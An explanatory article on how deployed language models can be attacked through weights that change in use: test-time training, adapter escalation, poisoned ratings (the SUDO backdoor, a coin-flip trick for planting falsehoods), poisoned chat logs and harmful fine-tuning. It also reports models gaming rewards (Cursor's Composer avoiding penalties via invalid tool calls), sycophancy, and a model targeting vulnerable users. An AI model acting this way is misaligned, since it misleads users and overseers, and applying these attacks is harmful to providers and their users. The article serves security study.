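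Several research systems change their weights in use. IBM describes Hope, a prototype from Google whose parts update at different speeds, with the fastest handling the immediate context. It builds on Titans, a family of long-term memory modules. Other methods update some of a model's weights on a long text as the model processes it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a paper by Fan and colleagues, describes a language model that edits its own weights. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same name, quotes the paper's description of the wall between training and inference as "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model examined its graded answers to maths problems and made an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. This research result doesn't show that anyone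 runs such a model as a public service.

Attacks on language models have so far mostly targeted safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied models that take a few gradient steps on material supplied with a request, answer it, and then return to their original weights. Training on the harmful request alone weakened refusals. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the two largest models hardly changed. When the attacker could also supply a few training examples, the average was 95%. Because the weights reset after each answer, the attack does not affect later requests.

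*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a chat service that keeps its changes for longer. The service trains a small add-on to the model, called an *adapter*, on each user message and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. The attacker sends 11 increasingly harmful messages on one topic, then a final harmful request. Gradual escalation can also work on a fixed model, so Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to a second copy that didn't update. Across 100 such conversations with each of four models, updating raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer and 22 points when the attacker had ten tries.

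To separate the effect of the adapter from that of the conversation, they also sent one model the final request without the conversation history. The original model gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries for 5% of the requests, and the model with the adapter did so for 35%. The earlier messages were no longer in the context, so they could only have influenced the answers through the weights. But the adapter barely affected the model's answers to other harmful requests.

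In this design, the attacker affects only their own conversation, because the service discards the adapter when the conversation ends. If a service kept one adapter for many users, what one user typed could affect all of them, but Feng and colleagues didn't test such a service.

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a detector, proposed by Antonelli and colleagues, that checks whether training has made a range of harmful texts more likely. In its original form, it flagged none of the 100 attack conversations with one model, including 73 that succeeded, probably because the adapter's effect was so narrow. The second was a separate safety model that screened each message before the main model trained on it. It flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. That test covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the screen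 would interrupt an innocent conversation. Feng and colleagues also tried two kinds of attack that avoid openly harmful messages until the end. Updating the weights gave these no consistent advantage, so milder wording doesn't seem to be an easy way around the screen.

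## Can user ratings steer what a chat assistant becomes?

Commercial chat assistants usually keep their weights fixed during a conversation, but users can influence a later version by rating answers if the developer trains on those ratings. Because the resulting model is released to everyone, an attacker with an ordinary account might be able to change the answers other users get. Users can also influence a later version without ratings if the developer trains on the text of their conversations.

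### How a click changes the weights

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the process that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

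Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, where $r$ is an answer's score. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers and learns from the scores the reward model gives them, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting version. Because the reward model can score any text, people's choices also affect answers that nobody has rated.

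A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's solution, a reward model that predicts how likely a user is to give an answer a heart emoji. Other methods need no reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the assistant directly on the rated answers, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does something similar with pairs of answers.

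### Why a small bloc can win a rare topic

Suppose a reward model has to score an accurate answer $a$ and a false answer $b$ on each of two topics. If $n_a$ people chose the accurate answer and $n_b$ chose the false one, the scores that fit best satisfy

$$r(a) - r(b) = \ln\frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

On both topics, 80% of honest raters prefer the accurate answer. Then 100 coordinated raters choose the false one:

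| | Common topic | Rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest choices, accurate to false | 8,000 to 2,000 | 16 to 4 |
| Score difference before the attack | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All choices after the attack | 8,000 to 2,100 | 16 to 104 |
| Score difference after the attack | 1.34 | −1.87 |
| Predicted preference for the accurate answer | 79% | 13% |

Training the assistant can exaggerate the change. If the assistant originally gave the two answers equally often, and the penalty for moving away from its original behavior has strength $\beta$, full training makes the ratio of their probabilities $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attack cuts the accurate answer's share from 94% to 2% on the rare topic but leaves it at about 94% on the common topic.

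SpamBayes had the same weakness with rare words. A real reward model differs from this example because it uses the same weights for every topic, so honest ratings on related topics may offset the attack, or the attack may spread to those topics.

### Backdoors from dishonest annotators

Early experiments studied annotators, the people a developer recruits to write prompts and compare answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who wants the assistant to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word "SUDO". The annotator adds that word to harmful requests and always prefers the more harmful answer. The researchers imitated this by adding the word to some prompts in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts.

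Poisoning 0.5% of the training data (212 conversations) was enough to corrupt the reward model. A clean model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, while the poisoned model did so in only 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy was normal, so an ordinary test would not have detected the attack.

Changing the assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data, around 5%. The attacker does not control the last stage of training, when the reward model can favour harmful answers only if the assistant produces them. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, worked at 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts in the last stage. With different prompts, the assistant would probably never encounter the trigger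 there.

*Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest to find such backdoors in trained models. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses how few of people's choices an attacker can reverse and still steer a reward model to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to DPO.

Theoretical results differ on how much poisoned feedback an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who add data may need a lot of it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one training method almost arbitrarily bad. Both results apply to specific methods and assumptions, so neither gives the amount needed to attack a commercial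 assistant.

### Planting a false fact with a coin flip

An ordinary user can rate only the answers that the finished assistant gives, and it will seldom volunteer the falsehood an attacker wants to reward. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple attack that avoids this problem by asking the assistant to flip a coin and reply with a false statement on heads and a true one on tails. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the reply is false and a thumbs-down if it is true. In one experiment, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle.

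The coin flip keeps both answers reasonably likely, which matters because the attacker would have nothing to reward if the assistant never produced the false statement, and training would have little left to strengthen if it always did. The attacker can also put the question "What is a wag?" after the instructions, so that training links the false answer to the question itself.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. They then removed the coin-flip instructions and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker had included the plain question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

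The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model went back to its old answers about wags even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's programs switched off the check that confirms a website's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier for ratings to shift a model between things it can already do than to teach it something new. The attack also seems to depend on the training method. They call the effect under DPO comparable, but they report only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers.

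Diluting the attack with honest ratings didn't help much. In a test with false financial headlines, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without any poisoned ratings and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. This fits the rare-topic example, since clean ratings on other subjects don't contradict the poisoned ones.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount, because their attack worked less well when the model trained twice on data with 3% poison than when it trained once on data with 5%. But repeating the same ratings is different from adding new ones. The headline experiment tests dilution more directly, although 10,000 ratings is far fewer than a large provider could collect.

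Hillel and colleagues also tried the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, which produced the attacker's answer 43% of the time. The prompt therefore works on a much stronger model, but they didn't test whether ratings would then change that model's weights. KTO may also make the attack look more effective than it would be with a separate reward model, because KTO trains directly on the text that the attacker got the assistant to write. With a separate reward model, the assistant would have to produce the false claim again during training before it could be rewarded for it.

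### Bad results from honest ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the assistant noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the assistant's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

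OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

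OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. But the episode shows that ratings from ordinary users had influenced the weights of a widely used assistant.

Most offline evaluations of the update had looked good, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI measured thumbs ratings in such trials, among other things, so the trial probably shared the bias of the training signal. A narrow attack could also pass a small trial, because few participants would ask about the affected topic.

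Meta had a milder problem when it optimized an assistant to receive heart emoji from users. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Han and colleagues warn that too much weight on hearts leads the assistant to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Honest ratings can also produce harm that reaches only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them,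 while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that needs no attacker. Like rare topics, rare types of user may be vulnerable because ratings from people with different backgrounds do little to correct the model's behaviour towards them. A malicious group could perhaps exploit this by posing as a particular type of user.

Adding safety examples as a remedy didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better overall. In a booking task, though, it led to a subtler deception, in which the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. All the users were simulated,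 so the experiments can't show how often real people give such ratings.

### Products that retrain within hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, while Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained models several times a day. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

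Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so training favours showing it only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

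The same formula gives a rough idea of how many fake acceptances an attack might need. Suppose Tab offers an insecure line of code to 100 genuine users and 10 accept it. The average reward is −0.15, which discourages the suggestion. If fake accounts then accept it 21 times, the average becomes slightly positive. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and the attacker would first have to get Tab to show the line.

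*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparative test on users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

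Cursor reported two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. At first, the training process discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Cursor also found reward exploitation when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on synthetic tasks, so this kind of problem doesn't require live users.

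Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to catch, because real users complain when the agent doesn't do its job. Users are less likely to complain about insecure code that runs correctly, though, and attackers can use fake accounts to submit approval instead of complaints. Neither of the two posts on live training discusses malicious users. The technique is also spreading beyond Cursor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source recipe for a similar accept-or-reject loop.

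### Obstacles to a real attack

The number of honest users protects common topics. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode, and no small group could outvote them on a popular question. An obscure topic may have few honest ratings, but the attacker's ratings still have to get into the training data. At Meta, users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10%, or about 100,000. A thousand fake hearts in that set would be 1% of the hearts. The attacker would probably have to submit many more, since the set was presumably a small sample of Meta's traffic.

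Account controls make manipulation even harder. A provider can require users to log in, limit how often they rate, and screen for suspicious patterns such as ratings at fixed intervals, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists as a warning sign. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which covers rigged votes in public model rankings, warns that manipulation is still hard to detect when attackers spread it across many users or cheat on only some of their votes.

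Ratings are also rarely the only training signal. OpenAI combines several, including ones for correctness and safety. Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. This protection is weaker than it looks, because Meta used different prompts for each reward model, so the safety model didn't directly score the answers that the heart model scored. Han and colleagues also left adversarial examples in the heart model's training data, after filtering out unsafe ones made little difference, and relied on the safety training to compensate.

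The attacker usually doesn't know how much weight the ratings carry, or whether the provider uses them at all, but could get some indication by asking each new version about the target topic. An attacker has few chances to adjust when releases are months apart, but would have several a day if the model were retrained every five hours. Fast retraining also gives genuine users more chances to correct the model once the attack stops.

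There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attack on a production assistant through ratings in this way. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about their findings, but tested the full attack only on open models and couldn't evaluate the safeguards of commercial ones. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but don't report a coordinated campaign.

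The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack on an obscure topic would affect few conversations, and a false answer would look like an ordinary mistake. A provider could tell the difference by training a second copy of the model without the suspicious ratings and comparing the two.

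## Can conversation logs carry an attack into a later model?

Several providers train on users' conversations as well as their ratings, which record only whether a user liked an answer. An attacker could therefore write something in an ordinary chat and hope that a model trained months later learns it. Researchers have tested parts of this route, but no published test appears to follow planted text from a chat product into a later assistant.

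### Which conversations providers may train on

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it may train on new or resumed chats from Free, Pro and Max Claude accounts if the user allows it (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company now uses the data unless the user disables the setting.

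OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it, unless you opt out". Sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. For Google's Gemini, whether conversations are used for training depends on the Keep Activity setting, which is explained in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

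| | Does it train on consumer chats? | Stated retention | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Outside the new terms |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days for temporary chats | Off by default, but an organisation can opt in |
| Google | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default, up to three years for chats that people have reviewed, 72 hours if the setting is off | Different terms may apply |

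These settings give honest users some control over their data, but they don't stop an attacker, who can open a consumer account and leave sharing on. Users can also submit a particular conversation by giving feedback on it. If a person who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, and Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with any feedback.

Some privacy measures could also make an attack harder to undo. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats even if the user deletes their activity. If Google later discovered that an account was malicious, it might struggle to find that account's chats among the reviewed ones.

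### From a chat to a training example

Suppose an attacker writes a false claim in a chat in March. The provider trains a new model in September and releases it in December.

In March, the attacker controls what they write, how many messages they send and how many accounts they use. They can steer the assistant's replies, as Hillel and colleagues did with the coin flip, but they can't write them. After that they have little control. They can choose not to delete the chat, which matters because Anthropic doesn't train on deleted chats. They can't see whether the provider has flagged the chat, which filters it runs, how many conversations it picks, or at which stage of training it uses them. In December they can ask the new model about the claim. If the answer is normal, they won't know whether the provider discarded the chat or trained on it without effect.

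Whether conversation logs can carry an attack into a later model depends largely on how the provider turns chats into training examples. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, but kept only the users' messages and had a Llama model write new replies. This removes any falsehood that a user coaxed out of the original assistant. In one version, though, the new reply takes the user's objections into account, so an attacker could still influence it. The project also excluded users who had too little history or gave no meaningful feedback, so a new account with one odd message would not have been included.

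*WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages, treating each one as a verdict on the previous reply. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, only 1% of the follow-up messages were positive. Some users complained after the assistant had correctly refused a sensitive question. The paper treats these complaints as noise, but an attacker could write them on purpose to make the reward model score refusals lower.

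Google has human reviewers assess some of Gemini's replies and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. A reviewer who recognises a false claim would presumably correct it. Anthropic and OpenAI describe steps to reduce personal data before training, but neither explains in its policies how it chooses conversations for training.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that amount has to grow with the dataset. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

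The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the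 attack.

Clean text probably offers little protection because it doesn't contain the trigger, just as honest ratings on other topics don't counter an attack on a rare topic. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of training steps that include poison, regardless of how many clean steps come between them.

If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, and a provider could make the attack harder by training on more conversations. But if 250 documents are enough, one person could write that many chats, and adding honest conversations doesn't help.

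### What the count means for a chat log

The 250 documents have to be in the training set, though, and a provider may train on only a small part of its logs. Suppose each stored conversation has a chance $q$ of selection, and a fraction $f$ of the selected attack conversations get through the filters. To place $n$ of them in the training set, the attacker has to write about

$$A = \frac{n}{q f}$$

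conversations. If the provider uses everything and 10% of the attack conversations survive filtering, 250 successes take 2,500 attempts. If it draws 1 million conversations from a billion, then $q$ is 1 in 1,000 and the attacker needs 2.5 million.

In the second case, if traffic doubles while the provider still draws 1 million conversations, $q$ halves and the attacker has to write twice as many. To get a fixed number into the training set, the attacker therefore has to write a fixed share of the traffic, here 0.25%. Honest users dilute the attack if the provider samples a fixed number of conversations, but not if it trains on all of them. The numbers in this example are invented because providers don't publish theirs.

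*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the corresponding odds for comments on public web pages. Of the 181,857 pages scanned, 3.4% had comments. In a simulation, 72% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text of the page, and 5.5% of those then passed a public set of filters, which treated planted comments much like real ones. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data, so 250 successes would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

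Those odds don't apply to chat logs. The provider stores whatever a chat user types, so an attacker doesn't have to find a page that accepts comments. But the attacker can't test text beforehand against the provider's private filters, as they could with public web filters.

### Will the effect survive further training?

Souly and colleagues chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pre-trained. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

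They also ran experiments on fine-tuning, which is probably closer to how a provider would use its chat logs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr had concluded the opposite about poisoned preference data. In this experiment, the attacker wrote the assistant's answers as well as the requests, which a chat user can't do.

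Two papers from 2026 tested whether poison from pre-training survives later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data so that a finished agent would issue a malicious command when it saw a trigger. When the trigger was a kind of file path that users might naturally mention, their largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

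The attack was much weaker with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to make models produce gibberish, so 250 isn't the threshold for every behaviour an attacker might want.

Graf and colleagues planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poisoned data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points, less than 15% of the original effect, while the smallest model kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more vulnerable.

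The form of the poison may explain part of this disagreement. Graf and colleagues planted only questions and answers. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary prose with conversation transcripts and found the transcripts far less effective. With the file path, the figures were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for transcripts, and with the rare string they were 10.5% and 0%. Chat logs are also transcripts, but this result may not hold for a provider that fine-tunes on its own logs, because both papers put the poison into pre-training and neither tested fine-tuning on logs. Such fine-tuning would show the model the poison in the format the assistant uses, and late in training, when less training on clean data would follow to weaken the effect.

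### How much of the route researchers have tested

The idea itself isn't new. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on preventing toxic behaviour in chatbots, includes updating a chatbot on recent conversations in its list of ways to poison one. The evidence for each link varies a good deal:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The provider stores a user's text and may train on it | Providers' own policies |
| Planted text gets through selection and filtering | Graf and colleagues simulated this for web comments; untested for a provider's chat logs |
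| A few hundred documents can change a model | Souly and colleagues showed this up to 13 billion parameters, for attackers who write the whole document |
| The change survives later training | Mixed results in models of up to 4 billion parameters |
| A user who can't write the replies can still plant something | Hillel and colleagues showed this on open models, with ratings attached |

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) comes close to a test with conversations. It studies poisoned dialogues from two dishonest contributors, one playing the user and the other the expert who answers. Because they write both sides, they have more control than a customer chatting with a real assistant. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues studied a different kind of model, a safety classifier that screens requests for an assistant. In a simulated pipeline,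 they found that hostile inputs collected from live use could corrupt the classifier's next version.

A chat log could therefore plausibly poison a later assistant, but the effort required and the odds of success are unknown. Both depend mostly on how developers select and filter logs for training, which outsiders can't observe.

### Nine months between cause and effect

In the March chat example, nothing about the assistant changes when the attacker sends the message. A tester who compared two copies of the assistant in April, only one of which had received the chat, would find no durable influence. A comparison in December between a model trained with the chat and one trained without it might find some. The attack's *write time*, when the attacker's input enters what the system keeps, is March, and its *effect time*, when that input changes behaviour, is December.

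This is a deployment-time attack if classified by write time, since the attacker needed only a customer's access to a released product. Classifying it by effect time makes it a training-time attack, because the false claim reaches other users through the weights of a new model. NIST classifies attacks by when the attacker acts, which suggests deployment, but its taxonomy places the similar attack on industrial sensors under training.

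The delay also separates the evidence of the attack from the harm it causes. In March, the people monitoring the assistant see at most a strange chat that has harmed nobody. In December, the people investigating the new model's false answers find no sign that anyone broke into the training pipeline. The provider has six months to find and remove the chat before training starts. Deleting the chat in January would protect future models but leave the December one unchanged. If nobody finds it, the chat could enter the training data of several models during a five-year retention period.

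## Does a hosted fine-tuning run count as training or as deployment?

A hosted fine-tuning run counts as both training and deployment, because it changes the model's weights and the customer starts it by using a released product. The customer picks the training data, whereas someone who plants a false claim in a chat has to hope that the provider trains on it. The provider then trains a model on the customer's data and runs that model for the customer.

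### What happens in a fine-tuning job

When a model's weights are secret, customers fine-tune it through the provider, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a user's message and the answer the customer wants. The provider may screen the file and refuse it. Otherwise, the provider trains on the file in its own private environment and gives the customer a new address (an *endpoint*) for sending requests to the tuned model. The customer never sees the weights.

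Training makes the wanted answers more probable. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, and example $i$ pairs a prompt $u_i$ with a wanted answer $a_i$, the training run looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This formula has no term for the model's earlier safety training. A change that makes the target answers more probable can also make refusals less probable, and the loss won't reflect that.

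The provider can change all the weights or train a small adapter. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes both options. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged. For a square table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows, it learns two thin tables, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the tuned model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 32$, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model and a small adapter for each customer.

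Some services test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation after the tuning job.

In the notation used earlier, the upload is an input $x$ and the training job is the update rule $U$. Here, $U$ creates a second state, $s_1$, for one customer without overwriting the released state, $s_0$, which everyone else continues to use.

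### Where NIST puts it

By NIST's definitions, a hosted fine-tuning run belongs to both stages, since fine-tuning counts as training and API access counts as deployment. Vassilev and colleagues' list of attacker capabilities handles the case better, because the relevant category, *model control*, doesn't depend on the stage. Model control is the ability to modify a model's parameters, and it covers both "public fine-tuning APIs" and weights that anyone can download. If a customer uses that ability to remove refusals, Vassilev and colleagues call the attack *fine-tuning circumvention*. They classify it as misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions at either stage.

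"Model control" overstates what the customer can do. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI let customers choose only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. A provider can also shut down a tuned model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That seems right about what a customer can get the model to do, but less so about what the provider can do afterwards.

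### Three attackers with three labels

At least three kinds of attacker might use such a service or exploit somebody else's use of it:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Main victim | Label under the two-stage split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants to remove the provider's restrictions | The whole dataset | The provider, and anyone harmed by the misuse | Training by what changes, deployment by how the attacker gets in |
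| An outsider who has poisoned the customer's data | Part of the dataset | The customer and its users | Training-time |
| Someone who wants to learn about the base model | Queries to a model | The provider | Deployment-time |

An attack by an outsider is the easiest to classify. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on its customer service transcripts, and someone posing as a shopper has filled some of them with bad advice. This is ordinary data poisoning, and the attacker may not know that the shop uses a fine-tuning service.

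In the third case, the attacker queries the model to learn details of its design or weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this *model extraction* and list it under query access. The attacker might first fine-tune a copy and compare its answers with the original's, but this doesn't change the base model.

An attack by a malicious customer is hard to classify. "Poisoning" is an odd word for data that its owner chose on purpose, and "deployment-time attack" suggests that the weights stay fixed. The right label also depends on who wrote the data and why, which the provider can't determine from the file alone. One customer might write 50 harmful examples, and another might unknowingly collect the same 50 from an outsider. Both would upload identical files and get identical training, but the provider should probably ban the first customer and only warn the second.

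### Safety loss from small and harmless datasets

Qi and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning damages a model's safety training. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama-2 model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The *harmfulness rate* is the share of answers that scored 5.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised the rate at which it complied with harmful instructions from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50%. None of the test instructions were in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful instructions in general.

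The researchers also tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still well above its starting rate, and using 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

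Screening individual examples for harmful content isn't a complete defence. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* both report that harmless-looking data can also make a model less safe.

These are old models, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the service may have changed. But researchers still see the same problem in open models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on maths problems, code or a standard text classification dataset, and that harmful samples in the data made the decline worse. The second result is the relevant one for an outsider who can poison only part of a dataset.

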